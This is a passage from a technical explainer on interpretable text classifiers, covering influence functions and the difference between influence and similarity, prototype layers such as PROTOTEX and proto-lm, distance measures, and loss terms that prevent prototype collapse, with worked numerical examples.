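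These mismatches are surprising because the global layer's own label predictions agree almost perfectly with the head's. They may occur because the layer's classifier, $W_u$, learns arbitrary associations. Training rewards the layer for retrieving phrases from which $W_u$ can recover the label, even if the phrases don't express that label in English. If positive reviews reliably retrieve a certain negative phrase, $W_u$ can learn to treat that phrase as a sign of a positive label. Consistent with this, the complaint "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter" appears as the explanation for two unrelated favorable reviews.

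The retrieved phrases can be more stable than the local ones. When Rajagopal and colleagues made the small edit to "it's a very charming and often affecting journey" described in the previous section, the top local phrases changed, but the three retrieved phrases and their order did not. They were "scenes of cinematic perfection that steal your heart away", "submerged" and "that extravagantly". The first suits the review, but the other two would mean little to most readers. One example is weak evidence, and stability is easy to achieve with unspecific explanations, since a layer that returned the same three phrases for every positive review would be perfectly stable.

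### Similarity and influence

Rajagopal and colleagues call the retrieved phrases the "most influential" concepts in the training data, but they define influence as cosine similarity. In statistics, the influence of a training example is its effect on the trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if a training example had been absent. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this directly but take far too long, so they estimate the effect with derivatives:

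$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, measures how the loss on training example $z$ changes with each of the model's parameters $\theta$, which determines the direction in which training on $z$ moves them. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much moving the parameters in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The first factor converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the new text. Removing $z$ from $n$ training examples changes that loss by about $-I/n$, so, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, a negative $I$ means the example is helpful and a positive $I$ means it is harmful.

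Similarity leaves out most of what determines a training example's influence on a prediction. For a logistic regression, Koh and Liang show that influence contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the training example's correct label. Suppose two training reviews are equally similar to a new one, but the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The factor is then 0.01 for the first and 0.40 for the second, a fortyfold difference that similarity does not reflect. A training example can even hurt predictions of its own label. In a test on handwritten digits, one image of a 7 made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

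The theory behind influence estimates assumes a convex loss and a fully trained model, and a fine-tuned transformer satisfies neither condition. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested whether the estimates still work for BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. For each test sentence from SST-2, they removed the 10 percent of training examples estimated to support the prediction most and retrained the classifier. Its confidence in the original prediction fell by 6.0 percentage points on average, against 1.7 points when they removed a random 10 percent. The estimates therefore help identify which training examples influence a prediction, but scoring 10,000 examples for one test sentence took about 10 minutes on a graphics card.

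Influence can also produce explanations that readers find absurd. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) measured how often the top-ranked training example had the same label as the prediction it was meant to explain. Across image, text and table datasets, the average was 89 percent for cosine similarity between final-layer vectors and 37 percent for influence functions. A few training examples with very large gradients dominated the influence rankings whatever the input. Cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the input and the training example, which removes the effect of gradient size, did best, at over 99 percent.

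Similarity may still find training texts that affect a prediction. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) found only a modest correlation between similarity rankings and influence rankings. Yet removing the 500 SST-2 training texts most similar to a test sentence and retraining lowered the probability of the original label by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.53 for the 500 most influential texts and 0.02 for random texts. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, removing the most influential texts had a larger effect, with a drop of 0.41 compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for the similarity measures. Computing similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds per test text.

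These results are encouraging for retrieval in general, but they don't transfer directly to SelfExplain. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared whole texts with each other, using vectors from the same layer, while SelfExplain compares a text with context-free phrases from a different layer. Developers could run the same experiment on the phrase store by removing every training text that contains a retrieved phrase, retraining, and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random texts. Without such a test, "similar training phrases" is a more accurate interface label than "influential training phrases", and even the similarity depends on how well training has aligned the two layers.

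## Building a prototype layer

Unlike SelfExplain's retrieval, a prototype layer makes the prediction depend on the comparison with training data. The classification head computes the label only from the distances between the text embedding and a small set of learned prototypes.

### From stored cases to learned prototypes

A prototype layer is a neural version of case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by comparing it with earlier ones. Doctors reason this way when a patient reminds them of previous patients with the same disease. The nearest-neighbor classifier in the previous section is also case-based, but it has to compare each new text with the whole training set, and anyone who wants to understand it must look through thousands of cases.

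*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the stored cases with learned prototypes in an image classifier. For handwritten digits, the encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into a vector of 40 numbers. The prototype layer calculates the squared distance from this vector to each of 15 prototypes, and the head turns these distances into ten logits, one per digit. The encoder, prototypes and head train together, so the network learns a space in which distance is useful for the task. A decoder can turn any vector in that space back into an image, so people can look at the prototypes.

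The head's weights show which digit each prototype stands for. The prototype that looks like a 4, for example, has a weight of −21.75 for the label 4 and weights between −1.27 and 5.06 for the other labels. The large weight is negative because greater distance from this prototype lowers the score for the label 4. In the simplest case, each label has one prototype with a weight of −1 and all other weights are zero, so the network picks the label of the nearest prototype.

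### One classification in full

Das and colleagues transferred this design to text in PROTOTEX, with the transformer BART-large as their main encoder. They left out the decoder because the loss term for reconstructing the input made training unstable, so people have to read each prototype through the training texts closest to it. For a text embedding $v$ and prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the basic calculation is:

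$$d_j = \lVert v - p_j \rVert^2, \qquad z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{cj}\, d_j$$

The head has no bias term and is followed by a softmax. PROTOTEX also normalizes the distances before passing them to the head. The example below initially omits this step.

The soup review again has the text embedding (0.4, 1.2), with one entry for praise and one for complaint. Suppose the classifier has three prototypes, two near negative training reviews and one near positive reviews. Each prototype has a weight of −0.5 for its own label and 0 for the other. All the numbers are invented.

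| Training reviews near the prototype | Vector | Squared distance | Added to "negative" logit | Added to "positive" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long waits | (0.4, 1.6) | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| cold food | (0.0, 0.8) | 0.32 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| great food | (1.6, 0.4) | 2.08 | 0 | −1.04 | 1.04 |
| Total | | | −0.24 | −1.04 | 0.80 |

The logit for "negative" is 0.80 higher, so the classifier returns "negative" with a probability of 0.69.

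Only the difference between the logits affects the label, so the last column gives each prototype's exact contribution. The review is closest to "long waits", but that prototype counts slightly against the negative label. All the support for the negative label comes from the review's large distance to "great food". Li and colleagues describe the same mechanism for digits, where an image gets its label mainly because its distance from the other prototypes lowers the other labels' logits.

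Das and colleagues explain a label by ranking the prototypes by their proximity to the text and showing training examples for the closest ones. If the classifier uses raw distances, this display would give "this review resembles complaints about long waits" as the reason for the label, when the calculation relied on "this review does not resemble praise for great food". Both statements are often true of the same review, but they are different claims about the classifier.

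### What a head on squared distances can express

Expanding the squared distance shows how much a prototype layer of this kind differs from an ordinary classifier:

$$\lVert v - p_j \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\, v \cdot p_j + \lVert p_j \rVert^2$$

Substituting this into the formula for the logits and collecting terms gives:

$$z_c = \underbrace{\Big(\sum_j W_{cj}\Big)}_{s_c} \lVert v \rVert^2 \; + \; \underbrace{\Big(-2 \sum_j W_{cj}\, p_j\Big)}_{a_c} \cdot\, v \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_j W_{cj} \lVert p_j \rVert^2}_{b_c}$$

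The last two terms are an ordinary linear head with weights $a_c$ and bias $b_c$. Even if the head's own bias is set to zero, the lengths of the prototypes still produce a bias. The remaining term depends only on the length of the text embedding. If $s_c$ is the same for every label, this term shifts all logits equally and doesn't affect the probabilities. The prototype classifier is then exactly an ordinary linear classifier.

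Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) showed this in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* for classifiers with one prototype per label and a weight of −1. They did not see the linear form as a serious limitation, since the encoder can learn any nonlinearity the task needs.

In the soup example, the sums are −1.0 for "negative" and −0.5 for "positive", so the length term stays. The difference between the logits is:

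$$z_{\text{neg}} - z_{\text{pos}} = -0.5\, \lVert v \rVert^2 + (-1.2,\ 2.0) \cdot v - 0.32$$

For the soup review this is −0.80 + 1.92 − 0.32, which is 0.80 as before. But a text embedding of (0, 5), which is all complaint and no praise, gives −12.5 + 10.0 − 0.32 = −2.82, so the classifier would label it positive with a probability of 0.94. This happens because the embedding is far from all three prototypes, and two large distances lower the score for "negative" while only one lowers the score for "positive". A builder can prevent this by making the weights for each label add up to the same total.

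The linear form also explains why a prototype layer need not reduce accuracy. For two labels, an ordinary linear head separates the embedding space with a flat boundary. Two prototypes placed as mirror images on either side of that boundary can reproduce it exactly. For more labels, one prototype per label is normally enough if training can place the prototypes freely. PROTOTEX has more than enough, with 20 prototypes for two labels. As expected, when Li and colleagues replaced their prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same width, digit accuracy changed by only 0.02 percentage points.

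Fixed prototypes are more restrictive. When the length term cancels, the head can only use directions that run between prototypes, so 20 prototypes give it at most 19 of the 768 directions in a BERT text embedding. Reproducing every possible linear head on that embedding would require about 770 prototypes. In practice, fine-tuning the encoder can move the useful information into the available directions.

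Training may still fail to find a good solution. PROTOTEX scored lower on propaganda detection when Das and colleagues removed the normalization step, even though a head on raw distances can express any linear classifier for two labels. The lower score must therefore have come from training, which also has to minimize loss terms that pull prototypes and texts together.

### Different prototypes, same classifier

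Many sets of prototypes produce the same $s_c$, $a_c$ and $b_c$, and therefore the same label and probability for every text. In the soup example, rotating the two negative prototypes by 90 degrees around their midpoint, (0.2, 1.2), moves them to (−0.2, 1.4) and (0.6, 1.0). Their squared distances from the soup review change from 0.16 and 0.32 to 0.40 and 0.08, but the sum is still 0.48. The rotation leaves the sum unchanged for every other text too, because for a given text the sum depends only on the midpoint and the distance between the prototypes.

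However, the explanation can change completely. The prototype that was closest to the soup review is now the more distant of the two, and both may be near different training reviews than before. With hundreds of dimensions, there are far more directions in which to turn the pair. The labels alone cannot determine which set of prototypes is right. The loss terms that draw prototypes towards training texts narrow the choice, but they reflect what the builder wants from an explanation more than what classification requires.

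This also weakens the deletion test from the first section. PROTOTEX passes it, but if the length term cancels, an engineer could calculate $a_c$ and $b_c$ once, discard the prototypes, and keep a classifier that gives identical outputs. Conversely, someone could take an ordinary trained classifier with two labels, calculate a pair of mirror-image prototypes, and present it as a prototype classifier.

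When a prototype classifier uses squared distances with a linear head, the boundary between labels is a hyperplane, or flat boundary, if the length term cancels and a sphere if it does not. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, suggest that prototype classifiers resist small changes to the input because they compare texts with prototypes, whereas standard networks separate the labels with hyperplanes. That difference largely disappears here, so any gain in robustness needs another explanation, such as the effect of the extra loss terms on the encoder.

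### Normalized distances, cosine and inverse distance

Changing the measure can change what the layer can express. The table repeats the soup example with four measures. For the two similarity measures, the weights are +0.5 instead of −0.5 because a high similarity should count in favor of a label. The inverse distance here is $1/(1 + d_j)$, one of several possible versions.

| | Squared distance | Normalized distance | Cosine | Inverse distance |
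|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "long waits" | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Contribution of "cold food" | −0.16 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Contribution of "great food" | 1.04 | 0.71 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| Probability of "negative", soup review | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Probability of "negative", embedding (0, 5) | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

PROTOTEX uses instance normalization, which in its usual form subtracts the mean of one text's distances and divides the results by their standard deviation. Every distance contains $\lVert v \rVert^2$, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves an expression linear in $v$. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all the logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order when there is no bias. The normalized version therefore assigns the same labels as some ordinary linear head, and only its probabilities differ. Normalization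 also makes the explanation easier to read, because a prototype that is closer than average counts in favor of its own label.

A linear head on cosine similarities is similarly equivalent to a linear head on the text embedding scaled to length 1. Without a bias, it assigns the same labels as a linear head on the original embedding. Rotating the prototypes around a midpoint now generally changes the classifier, but other changes leave it intact if they preserve the weighted sum of the scaled prototypes.

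Inverse distance breaks the equivalence, because each prototype raises the logit of its label for nearby texts and has almost no effect on distant ones. The boundary can therefore curve around individual prototypes. Moving a prototype generally changes the classifier, which ties the explanation more closely to the decision. A text that resembles none of the prototypes, such as one with the embedding (0, 5), reasonably gets a probability close to one half. Ordinary, unsquared distance also breaks the equivalence, because the square root prevents the length term from separating out.

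### Three other designs

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) uses an inverted distance. It also replaces the usual text embedding with a weighted average of the token vectors. A small network scores each token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, as it does for span scores in the span-weighting classifier described earlier.

This gives proto-lm a local explanation (the highlighted words) as well as a global one. Each logit splits exactly into one contribution per prototype, but not into one per word, because the inverted distance is not linear in $v$. Like the span weights, the word weights don't show which label a word favored.

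Proto-lm gives each label the same number of prototypes. The head's weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own label and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other label, and training then adjusts them. In tests with 1,024-entry encoder vectors, accuracy rose little beyond about 1,000 prototypes. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the number of prototypes matching the number of vector entries. The linear derivation gives that explanation only limited support, since proto-lm's measure is not linear and a task with two labels needs only one direction.

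The clinical model by van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, predicts diagnoses from hospital admission notes. There are 1,266 possible diagnoses, and a patient has 11 on average. A single embedding for a note would tend to fall somewhere between the prototypes of several diseases, so the model builds a separate embedding for every diagnosis. Each diagnosis $c$ has its own attention vector, which picks out the relevant words, and one prototype $u_c$. The prediction depends on a single unsquared distance:

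$$\hat{y}_c = \sigma(-\lVert v_c - u_c \rVert), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

This design is the easiest to understand because it has no learned head, so each prediction has one prototype and no weights to interpret. However, the output never exceeds 0.5, even for a perfect match, because a distance cannot be negative. This did not affect the evaluation, whose measures depend only on how the model ranks patients. A hospital would be misled if it treated the outputs as probabilities, and it would get almost no diagnoses if it used the usual threshold of 0.5. Adding a learned constant inside $\sigma$ would remove the limit.

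GAProtoNet, the design by Wen, Tan and Weber (2024), in *GAProtoNet*, gives the head a mixture of prototypes instead of distances. It has several attention heads, each with its own learned matrices that turn the text embedding into a query $q_i$ and every prototype into a key $k_{ij}$. Attention head $i$ then scores each prototype and averages the keys of those whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

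$$\alpha_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_{ij}}{D}\right), \qquad r_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\, \alpha_{ij} > \tau} \alpha_{ij}\, k_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, \alpha_{ij} > \tau} \alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in a key. The output layer receives the vectors $r_i$ from all the attention heads, joined end to end.

Wen and colleagues argue that earlier designs lose accuracy because distances alone leave out important information. This is doubtful as a general claim, since the derivation above shows that a few well-placed prototypes can match any linear head. Their own model also has a bottleneck, because the prototypes are fixed after training and a text can influence the label only through the attention scores. With four attention heads and 20 prototypes, the model uses 80 numbers per text, compared with PROTOTEX's 20. The extra numbers and the nonlinear scoring may still help, but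 the reported comparison cannot isolate their effect because the designs differ in other ways.

Like proto-lm's word weights, the attention scores don't show which label a prototype favored. In one published example, GAProtoNet correctly labels a restaurant review as positive. The review warns about the wait, and one attention head activates four prototypes about waiting. The texts shown for three of them are complaints, including one from a customer who left after an hour. If the output layer is linear, a builder can multiply each prototype's share of the mixture by the layer's weights to show its exact contribution to each logit.

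### Choosing Euclidean or cosine distance

*Continual Prototype Evolution* (2020) notes that half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1 equals one minus their cosine. The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity therefore depends on whether the length of an embedding should affect the label.

Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine distance for recognizing new kinds of images from a few examples. They suggested this was because their prototypes were averages of those examples, and the average of a group is the point with the smallest total squared distance to its members. That reason does not apply to prototypes that training can place anywhere, since they need not be averages.

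For text, vector length may distort the distances. *Reconciliation of Pre-trained Models and Prototypical Neural Networks* (2022), on finding names in text from a few examples, argues that the lengths of vectors from pretrained models bias distances towards word frequency. With one prototype per label, the length of the text's own vector cancels when labels are compared, so only the prototypes' lengths can cause this bias. If a learned head's weights have different sums for different labels, both lengths affect the result. Squared distances also grow with the number of dimensions, while cosines do not. *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners* (2022) reports more consistent predictions with cosine, again for images.

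The most dramatic result in favor of cosine comes from Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*. They trained classifiers for 200 bird species on top of a vision transformer. Cosine prototypes reached an accuracy of 69 percent, while Euclidean prototypes failed to learn. They suspect that attention produces embeddings that lie close to the surface of a sphere. Their Euclidean version used an inverted distance, however:

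$$s = \log \frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This similarity is about 0.01 at a squared distance of 100 and 0.0025 at 400, so prototypes that start far from the data give training very little signal. The failure may therefore be due to the inversion, and it says little about PROTOTEX's normalized distances.

Sourati and colleagues trained prototype text classifiers with both measures and found no clear difference in robustness. They treat the choice as a setting to tune. Cosine is a reasonable starting point for a new text classifier because it avoids the length problem, but a builder should compare both on validation data.

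### Binding prototypes to labels

A prototype can belong to one label or serve several. Binding each prototype to one label makes explanations simpler, since a reader can take similarity to a "negative" prototype as evidence for "negative". It also helps when the classification head computes label scores from squared distances. If every label has the same number of prototypes and all the weights are fixed and equal, the squared length of the input's vector contributes equally to every label's score and so cancels out when the scores are compared.

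Shared prototypes use capacity more efficiently when labels overlap, but they are easy to misread. One of the digit prototypes Li and colleagues trained looks like a 2, but its weight for the label 2 is −2.69, compared with −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. Someone who saw only the picture would assume it mainly represents 2s, although closeness to it matters more for 7 and 8.

A prototype assigned to a label at the start of training may not end up supporting that label. The initial weights of 1 and −0.5 in proto-lm can change, so a prototype assigned to "positive" may end up supporting "negative". Li, Rudolf and colleagues inspected the training images closest to their prototypes and found that the Euclidean ones had not become specific to their assigned species. To keep the assignment, a builder has to fix the weights for other labels at zero or check their signs after training. With shared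 prototypes, the interface should show each prototype's weight for every label next to its training texts.

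## Training prototypes without collapse

People interpret a prototype by reading the training texts closest to it, so it has to lie near at least one. Cross-entropy alone does not ensure this, because different sets of prototypes can give the same probabilities, as with the rotated pair in the previous section.

Suppose a classifier has one prototype per label, at (0, 1) for "negative" and (1, 0) for "positive". The vectors again have one entry for praise and one for complaint. With squared distances and a weight of −0.5 for each prototype's own label, the soup review at (0.4, 1.2) gets a probability of 0.69 for "negative". Moving the prototypes to (10, 11) and (11, 10) doesn't change the probabilities for this or any other text. But both prototypes are now far from all the training texts, and the nearest text is probably the same for both.

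Researchers add loss terms that pull prototypes and texts together. These terms can cause prototype collapse, in which many prototypes end up near the same few training texts.

### Pulling prototypes and texts together

Das and colleagues add two terms to the cross-entropy loss, both from the image classifier by Li and colleagues. With $m$ prototypes $p_j$ and $n$ training texts with embeddings $v_i$, they are:

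$$\mathcal{L}_{p1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\,\lVert p_j - v_i\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{p2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\,\lVert v_i - p_j\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ is the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest text. When it is low, every prototype has a text that can represent it. $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$ is the average squared distance from a text to its nearest prototype. When it is low, the prototypes cover the training data. Sourati and colleagues use the same two losses and call them the interpretability loss and the clustering loss.

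Neither term keeps the prototypes apart. If all of them lie on one text, $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ is zero. $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$ would then be high if the other texts were fixed, but training moves them too. The encoder can learn to place all negative texts at one point and all positive texts at another, with some prototypes at each. Both terms are then zero and the classifier separates the labels perfectly, but no prototype distinguishes complaints about waiting from complaints about cold food.

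*Why Prototypes Collapse* reports a similar problem in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabeled data. It attributes the collapse to training the encoder and the prototypes jointly. Early in training, prototypes drift towards redundant positions that lower the loss. The paper proposes training the two under separate objectives.

### Cohesion and separation

The terms above ignore labels, so a prototype could settle between positive and negative texts. In proto-lm, Xie and colleagues assign each prototype to a label and use two terms that depend on the assignment. For a text with embedding $v$:

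$$\mathcal{L}_{coh} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in F_K}\lVert v - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{sep} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in N_K}\lVert v - p_j\rVert^2$$

Here $F_K$ contains the $K$ farthest prototypes of the text's own label, and $N_K$ contains the $K$ nearest prototypes of other labels. The cohesion loss pulls the text and its own label's prototypes together, and the separation loss pushes the text and the other prototypes apart. The separation loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making all the vectors longer. Capping the distance or scaling the vectors to length 1 prevents this.

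The cohesion loss also encourages collapse. Suppose a model has two negative prototypes, and two negative texts lie at (0, 1) and (0, 3). If each text has a prototype exactly on it, the farthest prototype is at a squared distance of 4 from each text, so the cohesion loss with $K = 1$ is 4. If both prototypes move to the midpoint, (0, 2), the loss falls to 1. For any $K$ and fixed text embeddings, the average cohesion loss is lowest when all of a label's prototypes lie at the mean of its texts. In this example, $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$ discourages collapse because it rises from 0 to 1 when the prototypes move to the midpoint.

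Xie and colleagues say they use $K$ to keep prototypes diverse. They trained models with 1,000 prototypes, 500 per label, on two sets of movie reviews, and tried seven values of $K$ from 1 to 500. They counted a prototype as unique if no other prototype shared its nearest same-label training text. The share of unique prototypes was highest at $K = 1$ and dropped significantly as $K$ rose, while accuracy rose slightly. Since the minimum of the cohesion loss is the same for every $K$, the difference probably comes from the path training takes. At $K = 1$, each text pulls on only one of its label's 500 prototypes, so many prototypes may never reach the mean.

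Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, describe a cohesion term that instead pulls each text towards its most similar same-label prototype. Xie and colleagues object that this tends to draw a single prototype towards a specific text and may limit diversity. In the example above, the term allows more diversity because it leaves the other prototype free to represent the other text. The printed formula takes a minimum over similarities, which selects the least similar prototype, so implementations should follow the description instead.

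The best weights for these terms depend on the task. On IMDb, a set of movie reviews, Xie and colleagues tried 11 cross-entropy weights between 0 and 1 and split the remaining weight equally between cohesion and separation. Accuracy was highest at 0.3, and on six other tasks the best weight was between 0.1 and 0.3. The prototypes did not help with the task when cross-entropy had no weight, and both accuracy and prototype quality declined when it had too much. A weight of 0.3 is only a starting point for another model, because squared distances grow with the length of the vectors, while cross-entropy does not.

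### Keeping prototypes apart

A diversity loss acts on the distances between the prototypes themselves. The sign is easy to get wrong, as the published versions of a classifier called ProtoLens show. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, define:

$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \sum_{i \neq j}\big(1 - \cos(p_i, p_j)\big)$$

They add this term to the total loss with a weight of 0.001. Minimizing it draws the prototypes together, contrary to their claim that it keeps them diverse, since the sum is zero when all prototypes point in the same direction. The error matters despite the small weight, because with 40 prototypes the sum can reach 1,600 and add 1.6 to the loss, more than twice the cross-entropy of random guessing between two labels.

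Wei and Zhu (2025) correct the sign error in the conference version of *ProtoLens*, where they subtract the term and describe maximizing it. Both versions report the same accuracies, including a drop from 90.3 to 88.2 percent on IMDb when the term is removed. This suggests that the experiments always used the right sign, but anyone who copies the 2024 formula will train the prototypes towards collapse.

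Even the corrected term can fail to penalize a collapse. Suppose two of four prototypes point in one direction and the other two point in the opposite direction. The sum is 16, the maximum for four prototypes and the same value they give when spread evenly in three dimensions, like the corners of a tetrahedron. A classifier with two labels can therefore maximize this loss with only two distinct prototypes. The separation loss that Sourati and colleagues use has a similar weakness because it averages the distances between all pairs of prototypes. Pushing the two labels' groups further apart raises the average without separating the prototypes inside either group.

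*ProtoryNet* (2020), which presents a classifier that matches each sentence of a text to a prototype, avoids this by using only the distance between the closest pair, $d_{\min}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \sigma\big(\eta(\delta - d_{\min})\big)$$

The loss is close to zero once every pair of prototypes is clearly further apart than the threshold $\delta$. The constant $\eta$ controls how sharply the loss rises below the threshold. If $\eta$ is too large, the loss levels off at small distances and barely pushes collapsed prototypes apart. With $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, the slope is 2.5 at a distance of 1 but only about 0.003 at a distance of 0.2. A simple alternative is $\max(0, \delta - d_{\min})$, which has the same slope at every distance below the threshold.

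### Alternating updates in PROTOTEX

Das and colleagues do not train everything at once. They start the prototypes at random positions, so that the training data does not bias them, and then repeat two steps:

1. Choose a label and move its prototypes to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$, using only texts with that label. The encoder and head stay fixed.
2. Choose a label and update the encoder and head to reduce the cross-entropy loss plus a weighted $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$. The prototypes stay fixed. Cross-entropy uses the distances to all prototypes, while $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$ compares the chosen label's texts only with that label's prototypes.

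Within each step, the chosen label alternates from one pass through the data to the next. The algorithm excludes the other label's prototypes by setting their distances to infinity. Under this scheme, cross-entropy shapes the embedding space around prototypes that $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ has already placed near texts, but it never moves a prototype directly. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also alternates between two phases, and in one of them the model discovers prototypes without labels.

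The published settings for PROTOTEX can mislead readers in two ways. In the algorithm, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are the numbers of passes in steps 1 and 2, and $\lambda$ is the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$. But the paper sets $\gamma$ to 0.9 and $\lambda$ to 2. These values appear to be swapped, since a step can't run for 0.9 passes. The paper also sets $\delta$ to 1, and the counter that selects the label restarts in every round. Implemented as written, step 1 would choose the same label every time and leave the other label's prototypes at their random starting positions. To avoid this, the counter has to continue from one round to the next.

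### A prototype for the absence of something

Some labels have no features of their own. If a classifier looks for restaurant reviews that report food poisoning, for example, the remaining reviews may be about anything, and all they share is that they don't report it. Propaganda detection is similar, and 65 percent of the sentences in the dataset that Das and colleagues used contain no propaganda.

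They gave this background label a single negative prototype and used the other 19 for propaganda. Without a negative prototype, the classifier can recognize an ordinary sentence only by its distance from the propaganda prototypes. On validation data, ordinary sentences were always closest to the negative prototype, and propaganda sentences never were.

A simpler version without a negative prototype reached an F1 score of 0.62, averaged over the two labels, compared with 0.75 for the full model. However, the simpler version also trained all its parts together, so the gain may come partly from the alternating updates. The texts nearest the negative prototype are ordinary sentences, which do not help a reader understand why a new sentence is not propaganda. For this label, an interface could instead show the closest propaganda prototype and how far away it is.

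### Normalizing the distances

Das and colleagues measured collapse by counting the unique texts among the five training texts closest to each of the 20 prototypes. The count can range from five, if all prototypes share the same neighbors, to 100, if no two prototypes share any. It was 17 without instance normalization and 88 with it. Almost all of the 88 were neighbors of only one prototype. Normalization also raised the F1 score from 0.69 to 0.75.

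The version without normalization still used alternating updates, so those updates alone did not prevent collapse. The small batches may be one cause of the collapse. Das and colleagues calculate $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ within batches of 20 texts, about half of them propaganda, so the 19 propaganda prototypes have only about ten texts to move towards in each batch, and several have to move towards the same one.

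Normalization probably helps because it changes which prototype positions give low distance losses. Suppose each of the texts at (0, 1) and (0, 3) again has a prototype on it. The squared distances from either text are 0 and 4. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives −1 and 1, so $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ on the normalized distances is −1. If both prototypes lie on the same text, all normalized distances are 0, so the loss is also 0. Without normalization, $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ is 0 in both cases. The normalized loss is therefore lower when each prototype is closer to some text than the other prototypes are.

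But normalized distances no longer measure how close a prototype actually is to a text. The distant prototypes at (10, 11) and (11, 10) also have normalized distances of −1 and 1 from the soup review. And if a label has only one prototype and the builder normalizes over that label's prototypes alone, the normalized distance is always 0, so the loss never moves the prototype. Adding a small $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ term on the original distances solves both problems.

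A high count of unique texts does not guarantee that the prototypes differ in meaning, because 20 prototypes in one dense cluster could each have different neighbors. Das and colleagues therefore also used the dataset's 18 categories of propaganda, such as exaggeration and name-calling. They recorded which prototype was closest to each validation sentence and found that different prototypes specialized in different categories. Without such categories, a builder has to read the neighboring texts to judge whether the prototypes differ in meaning.

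### How many prototypes a person can read

Friedrich and colleagues use 10 prototypes and Das and colleagues use 20. Wei and Zhu tried 10 to 100 for ProtoLens and got the best accuracy with 20 to 50, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues used up to 1,400, but accuracy rose little beyond about 1,000.

Nobody is likely to read all the prototypes in a model that has 1,000. If each prototype comes with five 200-word reviews, the set has a million words and takes about 67 hours to read at 250 words per minute. With 20 prototypes, it takes 80 minutes. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues similarly call image classifiers difficult to comprehend because of their many prototypes.

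An interface can show only the prototypes closest to the input text. Xie and colleagues showed five in their user tests, but the head still uses all 1,000. If the 500 prototypes for the predicted label contributed equally to its logit, the five shown would account for 1 percent of that contribution. Real contributions may be more concentrated, so the interface should report the displayed prototypes' share.

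Collapse makes some prototypes in a large set redundant. If two prototypes coincide and the model doesn't normalize distances, an engineer can delete one and add its weights to the other's without changing any output. For prototypes that nearly coincide, Friedrich and colleagues let users remove the redundant ones and then retrain the head. It is easier to start with about 20 prototypes and add more only if validation accuracy clearly improves.

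### Freezing most of the encoder

Sourati and colleagues found that training did not converge when they fine-tuned all layers of the encoder. They tried BERT, Electra and the encoder of BART, and solved the problem by freezing every layer except the last. A plausible reason is that each update to the encoder changes the embeddings of all the texts, so the prototypes' positions are soon out of date.

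Freezing the encoder is not always necessary. Das and colleagues updated the encoder while holding the prototypes fixed. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000003, a tenth of the rate in PROTOTEX. Moffett and colleagues found that image classifiers with prototypes are very sensitive to training settings, and that measuring similarity by angle makes them less sensitive.

A mostly frozen encoder also limits collapse, since it can't easily move all texts with the same label to one point, but it adapts less to the task. Sourati and colleagues froze the same layers in the ordinary classifiers they used for comparison. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how much less accurate these models are than fully fine-tuned ones.

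### Checklist

A builder can run these checks on the training and validation data after each training run.

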